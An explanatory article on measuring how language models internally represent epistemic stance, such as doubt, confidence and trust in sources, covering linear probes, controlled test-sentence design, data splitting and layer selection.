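# How language models represent doubt and trust in sources

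## What epistemic stance is and what it means for a model to represent it

Epistemic stance is an attitude toward how likely, well supported or trustworthy a claim is, such as doubt, confidence or trust in whoever made it. People express it with epistemic markers, which are words and phrases such as "might", "I doubt" or "according to the ministry". Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text containing many of these markers and often use them in their own output. Researchers can investigate empirically whether anything inside a model corresponds to the stance rather than the marker because, for models with public weights, they can record every number the model computes while it processes a sentence.

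Here is one claim in four settings:

- Lake Baikal is the deepest lake in the world.
- Lake Baikal might be the deepest lake in the world.
- Elena doubts that Lake Baikal is the deepest lake in the world.
- According to a website notorious for hoaxes, Lake Baikal is the deepest lake in the world.

The claim is true and will have appeared many times in a large model's training data. The word "uncertain" could still describe the writer, Elena, the website's report or the model, and it would mean something different in each case.

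| Kind of stance | Whose attitude, and to what | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stance the text expresses | The writer's commitment to the claim, as the wording conveys it | Full in the flat sentence, weak with "might" |
| Stance of a person described | The attitude of someone in the text | Elena's doubt |
| The model's own judgement | How far the model treats the claim as true | Possibly the same in all four |
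| Trust in the source | How far the origin of the claim counts as a reason to believe it | Low for the hoax website |
| Confidence in its own answer | The probability the model gives to what it is about to output | High or low for "Baikal", when a user asks for the deepest lake |

"Judgement" and "trust" are shorthand here for states of a computation. They do not imply that a model believes things the way Elena does.

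The sentence about Elena shows how much these can differ. Its writer is fully committed to a claim about Elena but takes no position on the lake. A model asked whether Elena thinks Baikal is the deepest lake should answer "no" with a probability close to 1. That high confidence is about Elena's doubt, and the model may still treat the claim about the lake as true. If a researcher then finds a pattern in the model's internal numbers that appears with this sentence and not with the flat one, the pattern could reflect Elena's doubt, a lower estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, or just the verb "doubts".

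Psychologists have long used a similar separation to test children. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the false-belief task, in which a protagonist puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. To say where the protagonist will look, the child must keep the protagonist's belief apart from the facts. GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds on forty newly written tasks of this kind. GPT-3.5 often failed after a small change that made a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" transparent, so that the protagonist could see what was in it. Later work traced many such errors to gaps in the model's knowledge of the world, such as the fact that people can see into a transparent bag, rather than to a failure to represent beliefs. These are old models, but the difficulty of interpreting such errors is general, since a model that answers wrongly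 about Elena may still represent what she thinks.

Trust in a source differs from judgement of a claim when a bad source happens to be right, as the hoax website is about Baikal. Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, give an example from linguistics. A person who hears from a reliable source that Ariadne read *War and Peace* will pass it on as true, but should hold back on hearing the same sentence from a pathological liar. Trust belongs to the source, so it ought to carry over to the source's next claim, even if the hearer has no other information about that claim.

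A model's confidence in its answer can mean the probability it computes or the words it uses to express certainty or doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models from 2023 four-option exam questions, using many different prompts to elicit expressions of certainty or doubt. Answers with an expression of certainty were right 53% of the time and those with an expression of uncertainty 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The words therefore carried some information about correctness, but much less than a listener would expect from "I'm certain". *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) similarly criticizes existing work for not separating performed hesitancy from genuine epistemic marking, since a model can hedge as a matter of style.

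### The words that carry stance

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) sorts epistemic markers into weakeners and strengtheners. The best-known weakeners are hedges. Some hedges, such as "about" and "somewhat", make a claim less precise. Phrases such as "I think" lower the speaker's commitment to the claim, and linguists disagree about whether they count as hedges. Strengtheners include boosters such as "undoubtedly" and "I am certain".

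Factive verbs, such as "know" and "realize", also strengthen a claim, by presupposing that it is true. "Elena knows that Baikal is the deepest lake" conveys the writer's commitment to the claim as well as Elena's, whereas "Elena believes that Baikal is the deepest lake" leaves open whether the claim is true. The writer remains committed when the sentence is negated, as in "Elena does not know that Baikal is the deepest lake".

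Evidentials indicate where information came from, such as "I saw", "I heard" or "Wikipedia says". They can make a claim sound more or less certain, depending on the source, and some hardly identify a source ("they said").

The easiest way to measure stance in text is to count such words from a list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts words like "might", "perhaps" and "seem" as hedges, and words like "clearly" and "definitely" as boosters. It ignores a match if a negation appears in the three preceding tokens, so "not clearly" does not count as confidence. It does not exclude quoted text, which was rare in its material. In a corpus that quotes many sceptical speakers, the same method would attribute their doubts to the writer.

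Stance also comes in degrees. Giannakidou and Mari order three forms by strength of commitment, from strongest to weakest: the plain claim, "must" and "might". "Must" ranks below the plain claim because it marks a conclusion from incomplete evidence. Someone who sees rain through the window does not say "It must be raining". For the same reason, "It must have been a Tuesday, but I don't know for sure" sounds natural. "Might" commits the speaker to almost nothing, since it leaves the claim open without leaning either way. Human readers seem to take the plain form as full commitment. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of an AI system's answers. The participants chose to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengtheners, which are phrases that express certainty.

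The three-step scale stops at the midpoint. Doubt lies past it, towards "not so", and flat denial is at the far end. Extending the scale to include them shows the difference between two quantities that are easy to confuse: how far a stance leans towards the claim and how settled it is. Flat assertion and flat denial are equally settled but lean in opposite directions. A classifier that learns to tell "certainly" from "might" could have learned either quantity, and we would need examples with "certainly not" to find out which.

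### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

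Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text; a feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms each position separately. The list for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal once attention has brought in "baseball" from earlier in the passage. Both parts add their output to what was already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step:

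h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is its value halfway through the layer. This running total is called the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token alone, each layer adds to it, and the model uses the final value to predict the next token.

Where to look for stance in a model depends on both the layer and the token. In the lowest layers, the activation for "might" encodes little more than the identity of the word. In higher layers, the activation for the last word of a sentence about Elena's doubt may contain information about that doubt, because attention can carry information forward from earlier words. In models that generate text from left to right, attention cannot carry information back from later words. If the doubt comes after the claim, as in "Baikal is the deepest lake, though Elena doubts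 it", the activations for the claim's tokens cannot reflect it at any layer.

An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. The simplest way to get one is to average the activations on doubtful sentences, average those on confident sentences, and subtract:

v = mean(h | doubt) − mean(h | confidence)

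To score a new sentence, the researcher multiplies each number in its activation by the corresponding number in v and adds the products. A high score places the sentence towards the doubtful end. The idea that models encode concepts along such directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak form, in which some concepts are encoded this way, but substantial counterexamples to the claim that all are. They also warn that even when a direction works, the model may encode the concept elsewhere too.

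A linear probe is the trained version of the same thing. The researcher collects activations with known labels and fits a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum predicts the label:

p(doubt) = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers then test whether the probe's predictions hold on sentences that were not in its training data. The probe only reads the model and does not change it.

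Researchers keep probes simple because a large enough probe could learn to identify doubtful sentences without relying on the model's own representation of doubt, and its success would then reveal little about the model. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares probing to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, so can an adult, but the clues may still be good if the child gets lost. Similarly, a simple probe may fail even when the model does represent doubt.

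### Three conditions for representing a stance

Giannakidou and Mari argue that ChatGPT can only mimic a judgement. They model a person's judgement of a claim p as a measure μ(p | C ∩ B), where C is the evidence and B is the person's own beliefs and preferences. The measure comes close to 1 when the person considers the evidence reliable. They grant that ChatGPT has C, but say it has no B and no contact with the world against which to check a claim. If this is read as an argument about what a judgement is, it leaves open the more modest question of whether some internal state varies with stance and affects the output.

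However, they also hold that there is no evidence that ChatGPT forms anything even remotely like a representation, though there is evidence that networks of its general type can. Yetman cites Othello-GPT, one such network, which researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Retrained with a quarter of the game tree missing, it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time on games from the full tree, which a table of memorised games could not do. Yetman still denies that any behaviour settles the matter by itself. For example, a driver who reaches the school by a route she has never taken may have a map, or she may have taken every right turn.

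So researchers have to look inside, and they need to know what would count as finding something. A model represents a stance, in the sense that matters here, if:

1. a simple probe can read the stance from the model's activations;
2. what the probe reads does not reduce to the words in the text;
3. the model's output depends on it.

The requirements of readability and dependence have a long history outside AI. In *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a state that carries information, one that carries useful information, one that carries it in a usable format, and one that the system actually uses. The signal leaving the retina, for example, contains the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. Linear probing tests for information in a usable format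 but, as they point out, cannot show that the system uses it.

Under Jacqueline Harding's 2023 criteria, a state that represents something must also be able to misrepresent it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same test to neural networks that follow an algorithm almost perfectly. Yetman leaves out this requirement because a map that has everything wrong except the highways will still guide a driver who stays on them. Even if errors are not part of the definition, they are useful evidence of how a model represents stance. If a model's internal state registers a sarcastic "Oh, Elena is *absolutely* certain" as confidence and the model answers accordingly, the mistake helps show what that state is for.

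The condition about words is not on these lists. Stance makes it necessary, because stance so often arrives in a handful of telltale expressions.

A researcher has to ask the three questions separately for each kind of stance, and the standard of correctness differs between kinds. For a model's own beliefs, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject areas, and use as criteria, and finds accuracy and coherence insufficient by themselves. A representation of Elena's doubt has to match what she doubts, even where she is mistaken, so it shouldn't be judged by its accuracy about lakes.

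A probe that seems to detect stance may only be detecting particular words. For example, a probe trained on sentences with "might" and sentences with "certainly" may only learn to recognise those two words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score highly by memorising word identities, which is why studies need a lexical baseline, a classifier that sees only the words. Probes can also pick up other properties that correlate with the one being studied. Yetman recounts an experiment in which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to separate true from false statements using the activations of the model LLaMA. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, to below chance for some probes, so they had learned something other than truth.

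A model can also be sensitive to the wording of a prompt without representing stance. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou and colleagues inserted fifty epistemic markers into trivia prompts. On questions about capital cities, GPT-3 was right 14% of the time after "We realize it's…" and every time after many of the other phrases. A model that understood "realize" as a mark of certainty should, if anything, have done better. Zhou and colleagues explain the result by noting that in a popular training dataset, expressions of certainty tend to occur with questions and expressions of uncertainty with answers. Such an association could change the model's output without any representation of stance.

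Information can also pass the first two tests without affecting the model's output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that in one setting, when a model answered wrongly, a probe on its final layer still identified the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%. Neither study concerns doubt or trust, but a probe for doubt can also detect information that the model doesn't use. Researchers can test for this by intervening on the activations and checking whether the output changes. They can do so by steering (adding a direction to the activations while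 the model runs) or by interchange (replacing part of an activation with its value from a matched prompt).

The conditions do not strictly build on one another, since a model can use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations between images no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the same positions, yet swapping the activations changed the answer. A probe's failure to find a stance is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent one.

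## Building test sentences in which the stance varies and the words do not

To keep a probe from succeeding by recognising stance markers, researchers can write sentences whose individual words do not reveal the stance. Four short sentences are enough to meet this condition exactly. Researchers first have to decide whose stance the sentences express and how to grade it.

### Choosing a stance and grading it

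In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) discuss the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The company vouches for the phase-out but the sentence's writer does not, and a dataset with a single label for certainty cannot record both. It is safer to decide in advance who holds the attitude, what it is about and which attitude it is. In the worked example below, the people in the sentence hold the attitude, it is about a report, and the attitude is trust.

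The labels also need a scale. Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, used seven datasets in which people rated how far a text presents an event as having happened, from −3 to 3. A positive score means the text leans towards the event having happened, a negative score means it leans against, and scores further from zero mean more certainty. When a text says that plates "may have come" from a machine shop, their coming from there scores 1.4. When a text says that a rider "did not manage" to stay on a horse, staying on scores −2.5.

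Averaging ratings on such a scale can hide disagreement. Three raters gave one sentence −3, 1.5 and 3, which average to a nearly neutral 0.5, though none of them found the sentence neutral. Jiang and de Marneffe removed 250 sentences from that dataset because raters disagreed about the sign. A study of doubt could instead keep the spread of ratings as a second label, to distinguish sentences that readers disagree about from those they all find noncommittal.

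The labels also depend on who assigns them. The linguists who labelled FactBank, a corpus of news text, marked events reported with "said" as neutral, because people can report false things as well as true ones. Untrained readers often take the same events to have happened. The model that Jiang and de Marneffe tested did too, which accounted for 44% of its errors on FactBank, so many of those errors matched the judgments of ordinary readers.

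### Two earlier studies and what has changed since

That model was BERT, an early language model that is small by current standards. Jiang and de Marneffe trained it further on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest. Its best correlations with the human ratings were between 0.85 and 0.92 on six of the seven datasets. On the seventh, a news dataset with labels skewed towards +3, the correlation was 0.57. When they trained BERT on four datasets and tested it on two others, which focus on events embedded under verbs such as "believe" and "know", the correlations were only 0.60 and 0.59.

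Part of the explanation is that BERT had learned what usually follows from a verb. In one dataset, a narrator "was convinced" that an alarm had gone off. Readers rated this 1.5, and BERT predicted 1.13. Another narrator "was convinced" that some people would turn up at a house in Soho, "but it appears I was mistaken". Readers rated this −2, but BERT still predicted 0.98. BERT made a similar error when the source was authoritative. Readers gave 2.5 to something that a section of a legal document "requires", and BERT predicted 0.53. In a dataset with several sentences of context per item, 34 of the 55 worst errors depended on that context.

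*Navigating the Grey Area*, a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues, tested fifty markers in trivia questions by changing only the phrase before the answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's…". The study used 53 questions about capitals and 200 from each of three other collections. GPT-3's accuracy on identical questions varied by more than 80 percentage points, with the extremes on the capitals. Accuracy averaged 40% with strengtheners, which express high certainty, and 47% with weakeners. The frequency of a phrase did not explain the differences, since its predictability to the model had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03).

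It is less clear that certainty caused the loss in accuracy. Much of the loss came from phrases with factive verbs such as "realize", and nearly all of those phrases were strengtheners, so the design could not fully separate the effect of factive verbs from that of certainty. Comparisons between phrases about the same source were mixed. On one collection, accuracy was 60% with "Wikipedia confirms it's" and 57.5% with "Wikipedia says it's"; on another, the order was reversed. These differences are small for 200 questions, but they do not look like a general penalty for certainty.

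Zhou and colleagues also found that words of certainty often occur in expressions of doubt. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" from online questions and answers, 44 involved negation, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Their fifty phrases include "I'm certain it's" but not "I'm not certain it's", so they cannot show whether GPT-3 was responding to certainty or to the word "certain".

The 7-point penalty from 2023 is a result about one task and mostly older models. In the same study, the gap between hedges and boosters was 7.6 points for GPT-3 and 2.9 for GPT-4. Other tasks have given different results. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) tested seven models by naming a wrong option after each had answered a question correctly. As one would expect, the models chose the wrong option more often when it was presented as the correct answer than when it was presented as a possible one, by 30.4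 points on average. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that when language models graded answers, all those tested, including GPT-4o, marked down answers with epistemic markers, especially markers of uncertainty.

Murzaku and Rambow used a small trained model to find the events in FactBank and a large language model, without task-specific training, to judge the stances toward them. This improved slightly on the best earlier systems. Their best score for the author's stance was 78.9 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. For the stances of other sources in the text, it was only 25.3. The model was better at judging stance than this score suggests, because an answer also had to identify the right source and event. Of 326 errors they sorted, only 53 were wrong stance labels.

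### Four sentences with the same words

The way to separate a marker from its meaning is to cross it with something that reverses the meaning. "Everyone" and "no one" do this for "trusts" and "doubts":

| Sentence | Trust in the report | Sum of word weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone doubts the report | Low | e + d + c | 0 |
| No one trusts the report | Low | n + t + c | 0 |
| Everyone trusts the report | High | e + t + c | 2 |
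| No one doubts the report | High | n + d + c | −2 |

"Everyone", "no", "one", "trusts" and "doubts" each occur once in the low-trust class and once in the high-trust class. "The" and "report" occur twice in each. Now suppose that a classifier gives every word a weight and adds the weights up. In the table, e is the weight of "everyone", n the combined weight of "no" and "one", t and d the weights of "trusts" and "doubts", and c everything the sentences share. Both classes then have the same total, whatever the weights:

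e + n + t + d + 2c

To get the AUROC, we compare each high-trust sentence with each low-trust one. The four differences in score are:

- Everyone trusts − everyone doubts = t − d
- No one doubts − no one trusts = d − t
- Everyone trusts − no one trusts = e − n
- No one doubts − everyone doubts = n − e

Every difference appears once with each sign, so the high-trust sentence scores higher in as many comparisons as it scores lower. Ties count as half, which makes the AUROC exactly 0.5. The equal totals give the same result, because two pairs of numbers with the same total have the same midpoint, so one pair either encloses or coincides with the other.

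A classifier with a single threshold can still get three of the four sentences right. The last column uses e = t = 1, n = d = −1 and c = 0. If the classifier labels every score above 1 "high trust", its only mistake is "No one doubts the report". It can never get all four right, because both high-trust scores would have to exceed both low-trust scores, but the two pairs have the same total. An accuracy of 75% on four such sentences is therefore no evidence that the classifier uses anything beyond word weights, particularly if the researcher picked the threshold after seeing the scores.

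The AUROC is still exactly 0.5 over a larger set that repeats the same four sentences with "the forecast", "the witness" and so on. If different groups of four use different markers, the AUROC for the whole set can differ from 0.5, so it is better to compute it within each group and average the results.

The labels still need to be checked against readers' ratings of how much trust each sentence conveys. Someone who has never heard of the report doesn't doubt it, so "No one doubts the report" may convey less trust than "Everyone trusts the report".

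### What word pairs still give away

"Everyone doubts" and "one trusts" occur only in the low-trust class, and "Everyone trusts" and "one doubts" only in the high-trust class. A classifier that uses pairs of adjacent words can therefore label every sentence correctly by memorising these pairs. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a similar example, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. A classifier that memorised those pairs would misclassify "not very good" as positive.

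Placing a few words between "everyone" and "doubts" keeps them from forming an adjacent pair. In "Everyone on the committee doubts the report" and its three counterparts, every string of up to four words occurs equally often in both classes, so the proof above applies to these strings as well as to single words. But a classifier that detects pairs of words at any distance can still use "everyone" with "doubts" to tell the classes apart.

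Rewriting the sentences cannot stop combinations of words from predicting trust, because the combination is what makes trust low. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the output. If we also balance the pairs of inputs, every pair appears with both outputs, which leaves nothing to learn. In our sentences, we would have to label "Everyone doubts the report" as both low and high trust.

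In the crossed design, a linear probe could do no better than 0.5 if an activation merely added up contributions from separate words, so a probe that does better shows that the model has combined the quantifier with the verb. This doesn't establish that the model has a general representation of trust, because it might hold four unrelated combinations that the probe has sorted into two groups. Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing the probe on combinations of new words.

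Swapping roles controls for single words even more tightly. *Before the Choice* (2026) uses this method to study what models represent about an option they did not take. In one version of a task, one state leads towards a reward and the other to a dead end. In the paired version, the states swap roles but keep their labels, so a probe that relies on a constant cue cannot get both versions right. For stance, the pair could be "The editor trusts the ministry and doubts the lab" and "The editor trusts the lab and doubts the ministry", with the probe predicting whether the editor trusts the ministry. Both sentences contain exactly the same words, so adding up a weight for each word must give them the same score.

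### From four sentences to a few hundred

Some pairs need no markers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) uses an example in which a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case. The version that supports certainty rules out the white and black cases, and the uncertain version differs by a single premise. The model then continues "The stamp…", for example with "must" or "might". This design suits a study of the model's own confidence because the prompt establishes what can be known without mentioning an attitude.

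Researchers increasingly have language models write such variants. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote posts about everyday moral conflicts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites for unintended changes, and 94% passed every check. The study did not test Gemini itself, in case a model responds to traces of its own style. Trivial edits, such as a different location, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, while shifting the narrator's point of view changed 24.3%. A stance dataset also needs trivial edits, to show how much an activation moves when only the wording changes.

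Each stance also needs several wordings. Awuni and colleagues worded their contrast between a possible answer and a correct one in three ways, and the effects were 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points. The 95% interval for the average was 28.4 to 32.3 when they treated the wordings as fixed, and 20.7 to 42.0 when they also resampled the wordings. Adding more questions would have done little to narrow the second interval. They had native speakers check the templates in African languages for grammar and for how much certainty they expressed, and the degree of certainty was one of the things the reviewers disagreed about.

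As a dataset grows, the balance tends to slip. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, require that no single word make either label more likely, which the four sentences satisfy. They also show how a writer's preferences break this rule. If a writer discards a share r of the high-trust sentences containing "reportedly" because they sound odd, the remaining sentences with that word are low-trust with probability 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.5, that is two thirds, however many sentences the writer produces. To find such words, Gardner and colleagues calculate

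z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

where n is how often the word occurs and p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label in question. At two thirds, z is 2.4 for 50 occurrences and 4.7 for 200. Since the test runs over the whole vocabulary, the cut-off has to be stricter than for a single word.

### Splitting the data

Jiang and de Marneffe deliberately kept the mix of verbs similar in the training and test sets of two datasets. That is reasonable for measuring performance on familiar verbs, but it lets a model score well by learning a typical value for each one. An accidental gap in one dataset was more revealing, because its training examples used "misled" only in constructions where the event had not happened. "Someone misled a particular person to do a particular thing" implies that the person did it, and readers rated it 2.7, but BERT predicted −1.6.

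To test for stance rather than familiar words, the training and test sets should share no markers, topics or templates. Four rules follow from this:

1. Keep each group of four together. If only "No one doubts the report" is in the test set, both "no one" and "doubts" occur only in low-trust training sentences. A classifier that adds up word weights will then tend to get it wrong, and its score will be misleadingly low.
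2. Separate markers by root. "Doubt", "doubtful" and "undoubtedly" belong on the same side, as do "certain", "uncertain" and "almost certain".
3. Cross the new markers as well. "Questions" is close in meaning to "doubts", so a probe could score well on new words through similarity alone. "No one questions the report" makes that strategy fail.
4. Make every choice that depends on scores, such as a threshold, on a third set that is separate from both training and test data.

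Suppose that a dataset has ten topics, six templates and five sets of markers, in all combinations. That makes 300 groups of four. Training on seven topics, four templates and three sets of markers leaves these tests:

| New in the test set | Groups of four |
|---|---|
| Markers only | 56 |
| Topics only | 36 |
| Templates only | 42 |
| Two of these | 70 |
| All three | 12 |

The other 84 groups are for training. If the score drops mainly when the markers are new, the probe relied on particular words. Twelve groups are too few for a precise result, so the researcher should repeat the split with different items held out. Sentences on the same topic are also not independent. Awuni and colleagues had 1,415 observations from only 100 underlying questions, so they calculated their intervals by resampling the questions.

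Test sentences with misleading words are especially informative. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B that identify what kind of capability a user's request requires. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers given only the text.

### Common design faults

Doubt often takes more words to express than confidence, so a probe could learn sentence length instead of stance. Zhou and colleagues' phrases include "I would need to double check but maybe it's", while the neutral one is "It's". *Meaning Contracts* (2026), a study of how models represent meanings such as "hot", equalised the number of tokens by hand, sentence by sentence. In the four-sentence design, each class has one sentence of four words and one of five, so a probe can't separate the classes by word count. Using "nobody"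 would give all four sentences the same number of words, though some models may split it into two tokens.

A marker can also be tied to one topic. If "allegedly" occurs only in sentences about crime, a probe trained to detect doubt may detect crime instead. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with dates. If a test combines easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training, the questions the model answers correctly are nearly the same as the questions about the past. The remedy was to add obscure older questions that the model gets wrong. In a stance dataset, the equivalent is using every marker with every topic.

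If the people in the test sentences believe only true claims and doubt only false ones, a probe for stance could succeed by detecting only whether the model represents each claim as true. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) avoids this by testing each kind of statement about belief or knowledge with both true and false content. Stance and truth are still hard to separate completely because "Mary knows" implies that the claim is true, while "Mary thinks" can hint that it is false. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that "thinks" biased both language models and people towards attributing a false belief. Replacing "knows" with "thinks" therefore changes how true the claim seems as well as how strongly Mary seems to believe it.

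If a ministry always writes in formal sentences and a gossip site in exclamations, a probe for trust may only detect punctuation, so every source should deliver the same messages in the same style. A test writer can also swap the descriptions of two sources. One version might begin "The Harbor Post checks its facts and the Valley Post invents them", and the second might exchange the two names. If both continue "According to the Valley Post, the bridge has closed", they contain the same words and make the same claim, but only the second gives the reader reason to believe it.

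## Reading doubt and uncertainty from each layer

The researcher runs the sentences through the model, records the activations and tries to predict each sentence's label from them. Stance may be easy to read at one layer and absent at another, so the researcher uses a separate probe for each layer. The dataset sketched above has 300 groups of four sentences, or 1,200 in total. If the model has 32 layers and 4,000 numbers per activation, recording one token per sentence produces 32 tables, each with 1,200 rows and 4,000 columns.

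### Choosing a token

Most studies probe the last token because, in a left-to-right model, it is the only one that can reflect the whole sentence. A full stop is a convenient last token because it is the same in every sentence. Before the first layer, its activation is also the same, apart from any information about its position, so a probe there should do no better than chance. If it does better, the two classes probably differ in sentence length.

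In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object to deciding in advance which token a probe should read. In "Boston is in the US.", the claim is complete before the full stop, and the model's truth signal may not persist to that token. Their probe looks at every token and learns which ones carry the strongest signal. This is riskier for stance than for truth, because the probe may learn to detect the word "doubts" instead of the model's stance.

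The token position also determines what a probe can measure about a model's confidence in its own answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes on the last token of a prompt that asks the model how confident it is. The model gets this prompt once before it solves a task and once afterwards. Only the activation from the second prompt can reflect what happened while the model worked on the solution.

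### Fitting a direction

Suppose that each activation has only two numbers. Two doubtful sentences give (2, 1) and (3, 1), and two trusting sentences give (0, 1) and (1, 1). The means are (2.5, 1) and (0.5, 1), so the direction from trust to doubt is

v = (2.5, 1) − (0.5, 1) = (2, 0)

A sentence with activation (x, y) then scores 2x + 0y, or 2x. The point halfway between the two means, (1.5, 1), scores 3, so the threshold is 3. A new sentence with activation (1.8, 4) scores 3.6, so the classifier labels it doubtful.

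That label is less secure than it looks. The second number was 1 in every training sentence and is 4 in the new one, and the training data contain no information about what such a change means. Consider two rules that label a sentence doubtful if the result is positive:

| Activation | 2x − 3 | 2x − 1.5y − 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), doubt | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 1), doubt | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1), trust | −3 | −3 |
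| (1, 1), trust | −1 | −1 |
| (1.8, 4), new | 0.6 | −3.9 |

The rules give identical results on the training sentences but different results on the new one. Logistic regression could produce a rule close to either, depending on whether it penalises the constant b along with the weights. If the second number reflects sentence length, including long and short sentences of both classes in the training data would fix the problem.

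This problem is much worse with real activations. The 84 training groups contain 336 sentences, far fewer than a probe's 4,000 weights. With so many weights, a linear rule can nearly always reproduce any set of labels, even random ones, so accuracy on the training sentences is uninformative. Logistic regression therefore needs a penalty on large weights. Rescaling the activations at each layer also helps, with the scale set using only the training data. Without rescaling, the same penalty has a stronger effect at layers where the activations are small.

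### Choosing a layer

The researcher picks the layer on the third set of data, the validation set, before scoring the test set. Picking the best layer on the test set itself would inflate the result. If the probes at all 32 layers were guessing on the 48 test sentences in which marker, topic and template are all new, the accuracy at each layer would typically be about 7 points away from 50%. If the layers' errors were also independent, the best of the 32 would reach about 65%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can still make a null result look like a finding.

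*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of the whole procedure. The researchers studied how plausible an event is, which is a property of the event and not a stance, but the same method applies to stances. Their sentences describe events that are probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with yesterday). For each pair of categories, they computed a direction by averaging the differences in activations between matched sentences at the final full stop. They chose the layer by five-fold cross-validation, using each fifth of the data once for validation. They then recomputed the direction from all the matched sentences and tested it on three other datasets.

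The test measured whether a direction ranked two matched sentences correctly. This is easier than classifying a single sentence, because it needs no threshold and anything the two sentences share cancels out. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did as well as or better than the probability the model assigned to each sentence, for every pair of categories in the test data, and they also beat random directions. The advantage held on adversarial pairs, some of which contain the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In smaller models the directions did worse, and sentence probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable events.

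The best layer to read from also depends on how fine the distinction is. The inconceivable sentences became separable in the earliest layers. Probable sentences then became separable from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. A study of stance that tests only "certainly" against "certainly not" may therefore find a layer where "probably" and "might" are not yet distinct.

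### Testing for a graded code

A probe that separates two extremes may have found a graded measure of how likely a claim is to be right, or only a distinction between two categories. To find out which, a researcher can fit a direction to the extremes only, such as "The report is certainly right" and "The report is certainly wrong", and then use it to score sentences with "probably" and "might" without further fitting. If the measure is graded, these sentences should score between the extremes, with "probably right" above "might be right".

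This order alone is weak evidence, because the probe could get it by adding up word weights. In the table below, the word weights are 2 for "right", −2 for "wrong", 1 for "certainly", 0 for "probably" and −1 for "might be":

| The report is… | Graded stance | Word weights |
|---|---|---|
| certainly right | 3 | 3 |
| probably right | 2 | 2 |
| possibly right ("might be right") | 1 | 1 |
| possibly wrong ("might be wrong") | −1 | −3 |
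| probably wrong | −2 | −2 |
| certainly wrong | −3 | −1 |

Both columns separate the extremes and put the sentences with "right" in the expected order. They differ on the sentences with "wrong", where a graded code has to reverse the order of the adverbs, so the test needs both kinds of sentences.

The researcher should look at scores for individual sentences as well as averages. If the model has a switch that puts "probably" on the "right" side in 80% of sentences, the average will fall between the extremes even though no single sentence does. If the model has a scale instead, most scores for "probably" would fall in between.

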